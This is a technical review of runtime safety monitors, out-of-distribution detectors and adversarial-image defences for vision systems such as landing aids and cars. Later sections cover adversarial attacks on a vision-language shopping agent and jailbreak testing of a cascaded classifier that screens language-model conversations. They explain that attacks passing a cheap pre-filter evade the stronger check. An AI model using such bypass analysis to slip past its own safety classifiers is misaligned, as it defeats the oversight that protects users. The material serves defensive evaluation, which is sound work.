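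Surveys from the same period suggest that few firms were looking for attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their models or to detect and respond to attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that firms put more defences in place if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This is a sensible use of a security budget, but it can become circular, because a firm that doesn't monitor for attacks will rarely learn of one and so has little reason to start. Both surveys covered machine learning in general, and practice may well have changed since.

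### How much an empty log proves

Public records contain few confirmed attacks on vision models in cars or cameras. This may mean that such attacks are rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely an attack is to leave a recognisable record. If each attack independently has a small chance $r$ of being recognised and recorded, the 3/n rule from the testing of signs can be applied in reverse, so an empty log makes more than about $3/r$ attacks unlikely. That limit is about 30 attacks for a company that would record one attack in ten, and about 300 for a company that would record one in 100. If nobody checks, $r$ is zero and the log gives no upper limit.

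For a hidden stop sign, $r$ is probably very small. A car that fails to recognise the sign has no event to log. The driver may brake without noticing that the display stayed blank, and a driver who does notice has no particular reason to suspect an attack. If there is a crash, investigators may find what looks like an ordinary perception error, and the sticker may be gone by the time they arrive. Fake signs are somewhat easier to find, since the car records a detection.

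A log with no recorded attacks is better evidence against some kinds of attack than others. If an attack made thousands of cars run stop signs, people would investigate the crashes even if the software kept no records. The absence of such crashes is therefore evidence that large-scale attacks of this kind haven't happened so far. But an assurance case also has to cover the years after approval, when an attack might become cheaper or more profitable. Attackers can change their plans, so the rarity of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones.

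A developer with many cars on the road could raise $r$ without a better detector by comparing what the cars record at the same place. If 1,000 cars have recorded a stop sign at a junction and the next 20 record none, someone should inspect the junction, regardless of each car's suspicion score. The comparison would also find signs that have fallen over or are hidden by a hedge, which are likely to be far more common than attacks.

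## Safety monitors for unfamiliar scenes

Fog, glare and unfamiliar scenery can make a vision model fail without anyone attacking it. Detecting such scenes at runtime is easier in one respect than detecting attacks, because no one is searching for images that will get past the detector. Safety engineers usually call this kind of detector a monitor, and they have a standard design for connecting one to the rest of a system.

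### A complex controller and a simple one

The Simplex design predates deep learning. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running. It combines a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple controller that is safe, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers must design a separate switching rule for each system.

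The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex. A self-driving car's complex controller might plan a path through a busy junction, while its simple controller only brakes to a stop. A second copy of the complex controller would protect the car less, because learned components tend to share faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason for using different algorithms or different sensors instead.

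The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor therefore has to switch when an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, even if the complex controller would probably have steered around it.

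Radar can measure that distance without the vision model, so a monitor can compare the two answers. Many other tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. For those tasks, the monitor has to rely on indirect signs of an error, such as an unusual image.

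### One rejected frame on the way to the runway

Suppose an airliner descends towards a runway at 140 knots on a 3-degree slope. A vision model draws a box around the runway in each camera image, and the autopilot works out the aircraft's position from the box. One nautical mile out, the aircraft is about 97 metres up and 26 seconds from touchdown.

Low sun on wet ground makes the model draw its box around a taxiway, and the monitor rejects the frame. The autopilot ignores the box and relies on its motion sensors, which are accurate enough for a second or two. When the monitor has rejected five frames in a row, which takes half a second at ten frames a second, the switch gives control to the simple controller, which levels the wings, adds power and climbs away. The simple controller can't land the aircraft, but it can make this climb without the runway's location.

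If the descent takes another five seconds to stop, the aircraft loses at most 21 metres and is still about 76 metres up. But if the first rejection comes 0.08 nautical miles out, the aircraft is only 8 metres up and touches the ground two seconds later, before the climb begins. With these invented delays, a rejection is useful only when the aircraft is more than about 400 metres out. Closer in, the aircraft needs another fallback, such as a pilot who can already see the runway.

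Waiting for five rejections is meant to prevent a single false alarm from aborting the landing, but this works only if false alarms are scattered. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one will probably reject the next few too.

### Conditions, training data and competence

Dario and colleagues built monitors for the runway-finding part of this task. They distinguish three things that a monitor can check.

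An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the system is being used as its designers intended. One such monitor, for aircraft approaching a runway, compared the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, with fixed limits. The aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, within 4 degrees of the runway's centreline, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify simple rules like these. The intended conditions also included clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check for it because the data set had no weather records.

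A training-data monitor checks whether an image resembles the model's training images. One such monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set, for example in the outermost 1%.

A competence monitor checks a model's internal values or its output for signs of an error. One such monitor collected the values in the model's last layer for every correct detection in training, grouped similar cases, and recorded the range of each value in each group. Suppose one group's first value ranges from 2.0 to 3.1 and its second from −1.2 to 0.4. A new detection with the values 2.6 and 0.9 falls outside this group because its second value is too high, and the monitor rejects it unless it fits another group.

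*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific competence check. In its guidance, EASA asks for monitoring of a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation, and this check covers the last. Researchers first identify the internal features the model uses to calculate the aircraft's position. If those features are missing for a new image, the system discards the answer, even if the image looks normal and the model's confidence is high.

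### Half the errors, for a third of the images

Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway or drew a box that matched it poorly. The model made errors on 20.2% of the images. With all three monitors running, undetected errors fell to 10.5% of images, but the monitors also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of all images.

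Those percentages are shares of all images. Converting them into rates shows how well each monitor told right answers from wrong ones:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Training data | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Competence | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and competence | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
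| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The operating-conditions and training-data monitors rejected wrong answers barely more often than right ones. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of images. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut accepted errors from 20.2% to about 12.0%, so most of the fall to 10.5% came from accepting fewer images. More than a third of the answers the competence monitor rejected were wrong, compared with about a fifth for each of the other two.

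Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the gain from combining them is close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors overlap little, but random rejection would produce a similarly small overlap. Three independent monitors with the same catch rates would together catch about 51% of errors, and these caught 48%.

The operating-conditions monitor is still worth having because its main purpose is to keep the model within the limits that its tests covered, not to predict errors. The training-data monitor is harder to defend on these results. It rejected about 18% of even those images that met the operating conditions, which suggests that 22 runways were too few to show what an ordinary runway looks like.

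In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues tested the training-data monitor on the kind of problem it was built for. They altered the test images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. With the weakest noise, the monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of images. With medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the monitor rejected only 19%, the same share as with unaltered images. This blur hardly changes an image's brightness or colour, so a monitor based on such simple properties can easily miss it.

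The competence monitor did badly on noisy images. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. The noise may have kept the model from detecting any runway, leaving the monitor with no detected boxes to examine. If so, a simple remedy would be to treat the lack of a detection as an error, since the operating conditions guarantee one fully visible runway in every image.

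An approach from 3 nautical miles at 140 knots would produce about 75 images at one image a second, and the three monitors would needlessly reject about 23 of them. Dario and colleagues consider the system's availability too low for safety-critical use.

### Two ways to score unfamiliarity

Machine-learning researchers have developed finer measures than brightness and edge counts, and usually call this work out-of-distribution detection. Many of these measures use the model's own outputs or internal features. Dario and colleagues would class those as competence monitors, because an unusual value may come from an unusual image or from the model misreading a normal one.

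The energy score uses the class scores before softmax. For class scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, it is

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

and a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. (Some papers put a minus sign in front, which reverses the direction.) Suppose a sign classifier has three classes. A normal stop sign gets scores of 9.1, 6.8 and 1.0, and the logo on the back of a lorry gets 2.1, −0.2 and −6.0. The gaps between the scores are the same, so softmax gives "stop" a probability of 0.91 in both cases. But the energy scores are 9.2 and 2.2, so a threshold of 5 would accept the stop sign and reject the logo. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, while energy keeps it.

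The nearest-neighbour score compares the features in one of the classifier's late layers with stored features from the training images. Engineers usually scale each list of features to length one and measure the distance to the $k$-th closest stored list. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but suppose each has only two, the training images gave (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6), and $k$ is 2. A new image at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.28 from its nearest neighbour and 0.63 from the second, so its score is 0.63. An image at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 1.64, which means it is much less familiar.

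The energy score takes almost no extra computation because the classifier has already produced the class scores. The nearest-neighbour method has to store the training features and search them each time a new image arrives. Either score can use a threshold set on clean images, but that threshold becomes outdated if ordinary images change.

### Strange but right, ordinary but wrong

Both scores measure how unusual an image looks to the model rather than whether the model gets it wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate the difference by testing a CIFAR-10 classifier on increasingly brightened images. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing brightness levels. There is no obvious point at which the images stop belonging to the training distribution. If a monitor rejects every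 image at the first level, about four in five of the answers it discards are right.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 at the middle level of brightness, and a monitor separates the two groups perfectly. The monitor has an AUC of 1.0 as a detector of unfamiliar images, but it makes the system less available by rejecting 552 altered images that the classifier labels correctly. It also makes the system less safe by accepting 63 original images that the classifier gets wrong.

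An object of an entirely new kind is a simpler case, because rejecting it never discards a correct answer. However, a monitor that detects only new kinds of object will accept the model's errors on familiar ones.

Guérin and colleagues want testers to judge a monitor by whether it rejects the model's errors. They compared six monitors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using two network designs. Scores for detecting unfamiliar images didn't reliably identify the monitor that was best at catching errors, and good scores could give a false impression of safety. The monitors also worked better when the researchers built them from data that excluded the model's own mistakes. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and notes that training sets often contain images that the finished classifier gets wrong.

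A safety engineer could reasonably object that a correct answer on a strange image is partly luck. The tests in the assurance case cover only the stated operating conditions, so nobody knows how often the model will be right outside them. This is a good reason to enforce the limits of those conditions, but a weaker reason to reject every statistically unusual image within them, where testers can collect examples and count the errors. Guérin and colleagues' standard also requires correct labels, which a developer can obtain for known conditions but not for scenes nobody has anticipated.

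### Predicting the collision directly

A wrong answer from the model doesn't always endanger the system. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these changes, the cart's movements became so unlike those in training that they would have set off an alarm for unfamiliar data, but the pole stayed within its safe limits.

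Their monitor instead predicts whether the system is about to break a safety rule. For a car that must stay at least a distance $c$ from every obstacle, it predicts the next five positions from the last five and calculates the smallest remaining margin:

$$\hat\rho = \min_{t,\,i}\; d(\text{car at time } t,\ \text{obstacle } i) - c$$

If the closest predicted distance is 0.45 metres and $c$ is 0.30, the margin is 0.15. The monitor raises an alarm when the margin is smaller than an allowance $C$ for prediction errors. If $C$ is 0.20, it would raise an alarm here, even though the predicted path obeys the rule.

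The monitor sets $C$ from its recent errors, so that $C$ is large enough to cover a share $1-\delta_t$ of them. After each step it updates

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than $C$ and 0 if it wasn't. Lin and colleagues used $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$. An error larger than $C$ then lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which tends to raise $C$, and a smaller error raises $\delta_t$ by 0.0005. These changes balance when the allowance is too small on one step in ten. This method, adaptive conformal prediction, comes with a guarantee that holds however much the data change.

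However, the guarantee applies to an average over time. Over 200 steps, it still holds if the allowance is too small on up to 20.5% of them, and those steps could be clustered just before a crash.

Lin and colleagues also retrained the predictor on situations where it had made large errors. They tested the monitor in two simulations. In one, a small racing car drove around a square corridor with some of its 21 laser distance readings missing. In the other, a race car shared the track with up to five vehicles, although its controller had trained with only one.

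| Monitor | Five readings missing: violations predicted | Five readings missing: correct alarms | Five other cars: violations predicted | Five other cars: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| With adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

With five readings missing, the full method raised the alarm an average of 4.75 steps ahead, out of a possible five, while the alternatives raised it about three steps ahead. An earlier method whose guarantee covers only limited changes in the data predicted 45% of violations.

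The 94% result is impressive, but it came after retraining on the same kind of fault. Before retraining, the monitor missed 44% of violations, which is the better estimate for a car encountering the fault for the first time. With five other cars on the track, the adaptive allowance accounted for most of the monitor's performance but caused many false alarms.

Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free knowledge of the car's state, the map and every obstacle, so that they can separate safety prediction from perception. In the tests, the simulator supplied this information. In a real car, much of it would come from the vision system, so if the vision model misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same model will predict a safe path. Their approach could be used to judge which perception errors matter, but a separate method would have to detect those errors.

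### Sixteen detectors under attack

Since attacked images are not part of the normal training data, an operator might hope that an out-of-distribution detector would flag them too. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that developers can add to an existing classifier without retraining it. Even against fixed attacks, Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 inadequate. These are the AUCs for five of them, with perturbation limits for PGD and FGSM of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

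| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 0.436 | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.692 | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.845 | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 |

An AUC of 0.001 means that the detector nearly always rated attacked images as more familiar than clean ones. The energy formula suggests that this happens because PGD keeps raising the wrong label's score relative to the right one's, and a very high score for any class gives a high energy score, which the detector treats as familiar. In the earlier informed tests, attackers had to target the energy detector to evade it this reliably, but on ImageNet PGD did so without targeting it.

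The two Mahalanobis detectors caught PGD well on ImageNet. But the ordinary version performed close to chance against FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It had also failed almost completely against informed attackers. Lorenz and colleagues found that detectors tend to do well against either attacks or natural changes, but rarely both.

### Learning from familiar images alone

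A detector usually learns from familiar images only, but must then recognise unfamiliar ones from a source it has never seen. This part of the difficulty is more basic than the choice of score. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derived a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and used it to prove that, in some settings, no learning method can succeed.

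The training images and the unfamiliar source can overlap. If the training images include moderate rain and the unfamiliar source is heavy rain, for example, some pictures could come from either, and no rule can sort those correctly every time, however many training images there are. Designers also can't know in advance whether the detector will encounter heavy rain, snow or a new kind of sign, and the best rule may differ for each.

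Fang and colleagues point out that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, so the theorems don't rule out useful detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They distinguish uniform learning, in which one number of examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, in which the number may depend on the case. Several of the impossible problems become solvable under the looser, non-uniform definition. This is only partly reassuring for engineers, who would know that enough data exist in principle but not when to stop collecting.

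### Where a monitor enters the safety argument

Hodge and colleagues include out-of-distribution detection in every stage of a safety case. When engineers specify the system, they set its operating limits and decide what an alarm should trigger. While they collect data, a detector can reveal gaps in coverage and images that don't belong. During testing, it can identify conditions in which the model is unreliable, and its results can inform the decision to release the system.

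Hodge and colleagues want measurable requirements for detectors, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate. Developers can't test against a requirement for "a robust OOD detector." In light of Guérin and colleagues' results, the safety argument also needs the share of the model's errors that the monitor catches, not just the true-positive rate for unfamiliar images. For the landing system, a requirement might be that the monitor catches at least 90% of badly placed runway boxes within half a second and aborts fewer than one good approach in 100.

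To support the 90% figure at the usual 95% confidence, the engineers need at least 29 errors from separate approaches, and the monitor must catch all of them. To show that it aborts no more than one good landing in 100, they need about 300 good approaches without a false abort. They also need evidence that the simple controller works from every position in which it might take over, including those in the last 400 metres.

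A monitor's design affects how much its results add to the model's. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which use the model's own features, from wrappers, which run a separate algorithm around the model. Filters are efficient, but their performance depends closely on the model's. If the features don't capture a faint runway marking, a filter built on them can't detect that the marking is missing. A wrapper can be somewhat more independent of the model, but it requires extra computation.

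Alarms with different causes call for different responses. A blurred road sign may mean a dirty lens, while a sharp image of an unknown sign may mean the road authority has introduced a new one. Scenes can change suddenly, as when the lights fail in a warehouse, or over months, as when plants grow around a farm robot. A monitor that checks one frame at a time can miss a slow change if each frame differs only slightly from the last.

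When such changes lead developers to retrain the model, Hodge and colleagues expect them to revise the detector and the safety case as well. A competence monitor like the one in the landing study needs this revision because its recorded ranges come from the old model's last layer and may not apply to the new model.

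## What a cheap pre-filter adds to an expensive defence

When a detector rejects a frame, the system can pass it to a defence that is too slow to run on every image and use that defence's answer, instead of falling back on a map or a safe stop. The detector's value as a pre-filter depends on how well the slow defence works by itself, how long it takes, and what happens to the attacks that the detector accepts.

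### What the expensive defences achieve

Adversarial training has the most test results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary models with 186 adversarially trained ones from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The adversarially trained models date from 2024 or earlier. On clean images, the CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture, and the ImageNet models were 8.5 points less accurate. The ordinary ImageNet models were trained with their original recipes, and newer ones would probably widen the gap.

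All the extra computation happens during training. The finished model runs once per image, like any other model of its size.

Purification, by contrast, doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it adds processing time to every image. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time per ImageNet image to 1.08 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Earlier purifiers took between 4 and 47 seconds. NADD's diffusion model needs only 29 steps. It adds more noise than earlier purifiers did, and corrects the image during denoising to keep it close to the input.

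Nguyen and colleagues claim that their 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet is a record for both purification and adversarial training. But the adversarially trained models in their comparison scored 28% to 39%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-tested newer adversarially trained models on 1,000 ImageNet images with the same attack and limit. One with just 23 million parameters reached 49.5% without a diffusion model.

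The 44.2% may also be too high. Purification is random, so an attacker has to average gradients over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies have found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based defences and that PGD with EOT tests them better. NADD's results on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, since with one classifier it scored 71.1% under AutoAttack but 59.5% under PGD with EOT.

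Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used randomized smoothing in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, running a classifier 2,000 times per image. For 70.1% of ImageNet images, they could certify that the label wouldn't change under L2 changes of up to 0.14, but a fifth of the certified labels were wrong. Within that distance, an attacker could change only about 1,270 of an image's 150,528 values by one brightness step each.

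The original smoothing method ran the model up to 100,000 times per image. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image. Newer methods are faster, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times.

| Defence | Test | Clean images right | Attacked images right | Work per image in use |
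|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, most robust model | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | One run of the classifier |
| Adversarial training, most robust model | ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | about 78% (average of the top ten) | about 62% | One run of the classifier |
| Purification, NADD | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 90.2% | 59.5% | One diffusion run, then the classifier |
| Purification, NADD | ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 76.2% | 44.2% | 1.08 seconds |
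| Randomized smoothing | ImageNet, L2 0.14 | at least 56.1% | at least 56.1% | 2,000 runs of the classifier |

A pre-filter can save time only if the defence behind it adds processing time for each image, as purification and smoothing do. It saves no time in front of an adversarially trained classifier, which is also the most robust of the three defences in these tests.

### JPEG and diffusion in front of a shopping agent

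Some filters that need little compute are meant to remove an attack rather than detect it. JPEG compression is the usual example. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared it with diffusion purifiers on images given to an AI agent, a program that acts on what a screen shows. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model. It received a picture of a web-shop page with five products and had to choose the requested one.

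The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is easily visible but leaves the product recognisable. One attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence. The other knew both, and optimised the photo through the defence on the very page under test. These are the shares of 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly:

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
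|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Accuracy with JPEG fell from 40.0% to 8.3% once the attacker knew about it, so most of its protection depended on the attacker not knowing. The diffusion purifiers kept more, but their figures in the last column are upper bounds. On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues ran the informed attack for three times as long and added a restart. Accuracy fell by another 15 points for the purifier with one noise level and by 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer. The 2.5-point drop is only mildly reassuring, because Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy on those 20 pages was 97.5% before the longer attack, far higher than on the full set. Lin and colleagues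 give no such check for the version with more noise, so there is more reason to be cautious about its 80.8%.

Each decision also took longer than a single purification run, because purification is random and the agent combined several runs. Lin and colleagues' shortened version of Divide-and-Conquer took 1.05 seconds per run on an H100, compared with 45.6 seconds for the original, so a decision based on four runs took 4.2 seconds. On photographs containing text, the best results needed 20 runs of 1.41 seconds each. Using only four runs raised the accuracy lost on clean photographs from 4.0 to 10.8 points.

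### What a gated design saves

In a gated design, every image goes through the pre-filter, and only flagged images go on to the expensive defence. If $c_d$ is the cost of the detector, $c_e$ the cost of the expensive defence, and $q$ the share of images flagged, the average cost per image is

$$C = c_d + q\,c_e$$

If a share $\pi$ of images are attacks, the flagged share is

$$q = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

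When attacks are rare, $q$ is almost exactly the false-positive rate, so false alarms account for nearly all of the expensive computation.

Suppose the detector takes 5 milliseconds per image and the purifier takes 1,080. If 5% of images are flagged, the average time per image is 5 + 54 = 59 milliseconds, about 18 times faster than purifying everything. If 1% are flagged, it is 15.8 milliseconds, about 68 times faster. The speedup can't exceed $1/q$, where $q$ is the fraction of images flagged, so with a 5% false-positive rate, even a detector that took no time could make the defence at most 20 times faster.

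Even if the average time per frame is low, a car can face two problems. A flagged frame still takes 1.085 seconds to process, and a car at 30 mph travels about 14.5 metres in that time. One purifier running on an H100 can also clean only 0.93 frames a second, so it can't keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second if more than 3.1% of frames are flagged, which rules out a 5% flag rate.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades like this to the object detector that Viola and Jones published in 2001. That detector discarded most candidates with a step that needed little computation, and ran the heavier steps only on the doubtful ones.

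A recent example from outside vision fits the cost formula closely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens conversations with its language models for attempts to get help with weapons. In one version, the first stage used about a third as much compute per conversation as the second and flagged about 10% of conversations. The formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on every conversation. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the paper reports.

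The final version replaced the pre-filter with a probe, a weighted sum of values that the language model already computes. The probe adds almost no compute and flagged 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure. Cunningham and colleagues also report a factor of about eight. The final version used about 40 times less compute than a design that ran one large classifier on everything, though part of that saving came from a newer model and other engineering improvements. The system refused only 0.05% of traffic.

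### The floor under the attacker's success

An attack that the pre-filter accepts never meets the expensive defence. Suppose an attacker can fool the unprotected classifier on practically any image, which is realistic for an ordinary network at 8/255. Let $b$ be the bypass rate, and let $s$ be the share of flagged attacks that also beat the expensive defence. Then the attacker's success rate is

$$S_{\text{gated}} = b + (1-b)\,s \;\ge\; b$$

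Even if the expensive defence never fails, the attacker's success rate is at least the pre-filter's bypass rate. That rate was measured at 57% for the adversarially trained verifier on CIFAR-10, so the attacker succeeds at least 57% of the time.

Real purifiers fail against some attacks. If $s$ is 40%, close to NADD's result on CIFAR-10, then 57% + 0.43 × 40% = 74% of attacks on the gated system succeed. If the purifier by itself also fails against 40% of attacks, adding the pre-filter nearly doubles the attacker's success rate. The increase is $b(1-s)$, so keeping it to one percentage point requires a bypass rate of at most 1.7%. No single-image detector in the earlier informed tests at 8/255 came close to that rate by itself.

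A benchmark with fixed attacks would hide most of this loss. Suppose the pre-filter misses 5% of fixed attacks and the purifier fails on 10% of them. The gated system then fails on 14.5%, which is 4.5 points more than the purifier alone. An engineer might accept that difference for an 18-fold saving, without knowing that an informed attacker raises the difference to 34 points.

The floor also applies to Anthropic's cascade, since the second classifier never examines a conversation that the probe doesn't flag. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had people attack the whole cascade for about 1,700 hours. In 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, and none found a method that worked on all eight test questions. They could only submit text and read the replies, so their results are weak evidence about a device that an attacker can take apart. Using automated tools and considerable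 effort, experts outside the test programme found general methods against the previous version.

### Running both defences on every frame

In a serial design, every image goes through both the pre-filter and the expensive defence, and the system falls back if the pre-filter flags the image. To succeed, an attacker now needs an image that passes the pre-filter and also fools the expensive defence. The success rate can't be higher than either defence would allow alone:

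$$S_{\text{serial}} \le \min(b, s)$$

The next table uses the same invented compute requirements and error rates, with a pre-filter that flags 5% of clean images and a purifier that fails equally often on flagged and accepted attacks.

| Design | Average time per clean frame | Fixed attacks that succeed | Informed attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filter with fallback | 5 ms | 5% | 57% |
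| Purifier on every frame | 1,080 ms | 10% | 40% |
| Gated | 59 ms | 14.5% | 74% |
| Serial | 1,085 ms | at most 5% | at most 40% |

If the two defences failed independently, informed attacks on the serial design would succeed only 23% of the time. This estimate is untested and optimistic, because the attacker would design one image to beat both defences.

The gated design does worse against attacks than the pre-filter alone because it sends flagged images to the purifier, where an attack may still succeed. With the pre-filter alone, a flagged attack triggers the fallback and fails. The purifier does improve availability by avoiding unnecessary fallbacks on clean images.

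The serial design saves no computation, and its pre-filter still sends 5% of clean frames to the fallback. It makes most sense with an adversarially trained classifier, because running both on every frame takes little more computation than running the detector alone. The best evidence here for any combination also comes from pairing a detector with such a classifier. The layer-comparison detector stopped more than half of the informed attacks that fooled the classifier. Adversarial training also greatly reduced false alarms in certified detection.

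Gating can also be used with adversarial training, to recover clean accuracy instead of time, but the 57% floor applies again because the ordinary model handles every attack that the pre-filter misses. If the ordinary model gets 96% of clean images right, the robust one gets 88%, and the pre-filter sends 5% of clean images to the robust one, the pair gets about 95.6% right.

### A cheap stage with a proven error rate

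The floor would do less harm if it were provably low. Zargarbashi and colleagues built a cascade with such a proof for randomized smoothing certificates. The first stage, which takes little compute, adds noise to the image once, runs the classifier, and approves the label if, for example, its top score is high enough. If the label isn't approved, the image goes through full certification.

A false approval occurs when an attacker has changed the label and the cheap stage approves it anyway. Zargarbashi and colleagues choose the threshold from clean calibration images so that false approvals occur on at most 5% of future images on average, even if an attacker makes the worst possible change within the L2 limit to every one of them. The added noise makes this possible, because it limits how much a small change to the image can alter the chance of any outcome. In the simplest version of the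 method, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an L2 limit of 0.14, the calibration has to meet a stricter target:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \frac{0.14}{0.5}\right) \approx 0.027$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the error rate on noisy calibration images is at most 2.7%, no attack within the limit can raise the average above 5%.

On ImageNet, the cascade ran the classifier 829 times per image instead of 2,000, making it 2.4 times faster. The saving is modest because about 40% of images still went on to full smoothing. The cascade certified 72.4% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing alone. The 2.29-point difference is exactly the error rate that Zargarbashi and colleagues report, so the cascade certifies more images only because the pre-filter certifies some that full smoothing would not.

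A proven limit of 5% is much better than a measured lower bound of 57%, though it covers far smaller changes. The limit is also an average over images, so the fast stage could fail every time on one particular stop sign and still meet it by failing rarely enough on others. The cascade is faster than full smoothing but lacks the individual guarantee that full smoothing gives each certified image.

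### Letting suspicion set the strength

A system could also use a suspicion score to decide how strongly to purify each image. SSNI, a diffusion purifier, estimates how far an image is from normal ones and adds more noise when the estimate is high. Clean images should then lose less detail, while attacked ones still get strong purification.

Lin and colleagues tested this on the web-shop pages and found that the attack barely changed the estimate. On a scale from 0 to 1, SSNI's average noise level was 0.0785 on clean product photos and 0.0793 on the same photos after one type of attack. When attackers didn't know about the defence, the agent chose correctly on 56.7% of pages with SSNI and on 75.0% with a fixed noise level that had the same effect on clean accuracy. A separate set of 273 pages gave almost the same difference.

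This is a milder form of the bypass problem, since an attack that doesn't look suspicious gets too little purification. SSNI's designers built it for faint changes, and on text photographs with an 8/255 limit, it kept 84.7% of answers right, close to Divide-and-Conquer's 87.6%. But it didn't save computation in these tests. One run on a web-shop page took 12.4 seconds, nearly 12 times as long as the shortened Divide-and-Conquer.

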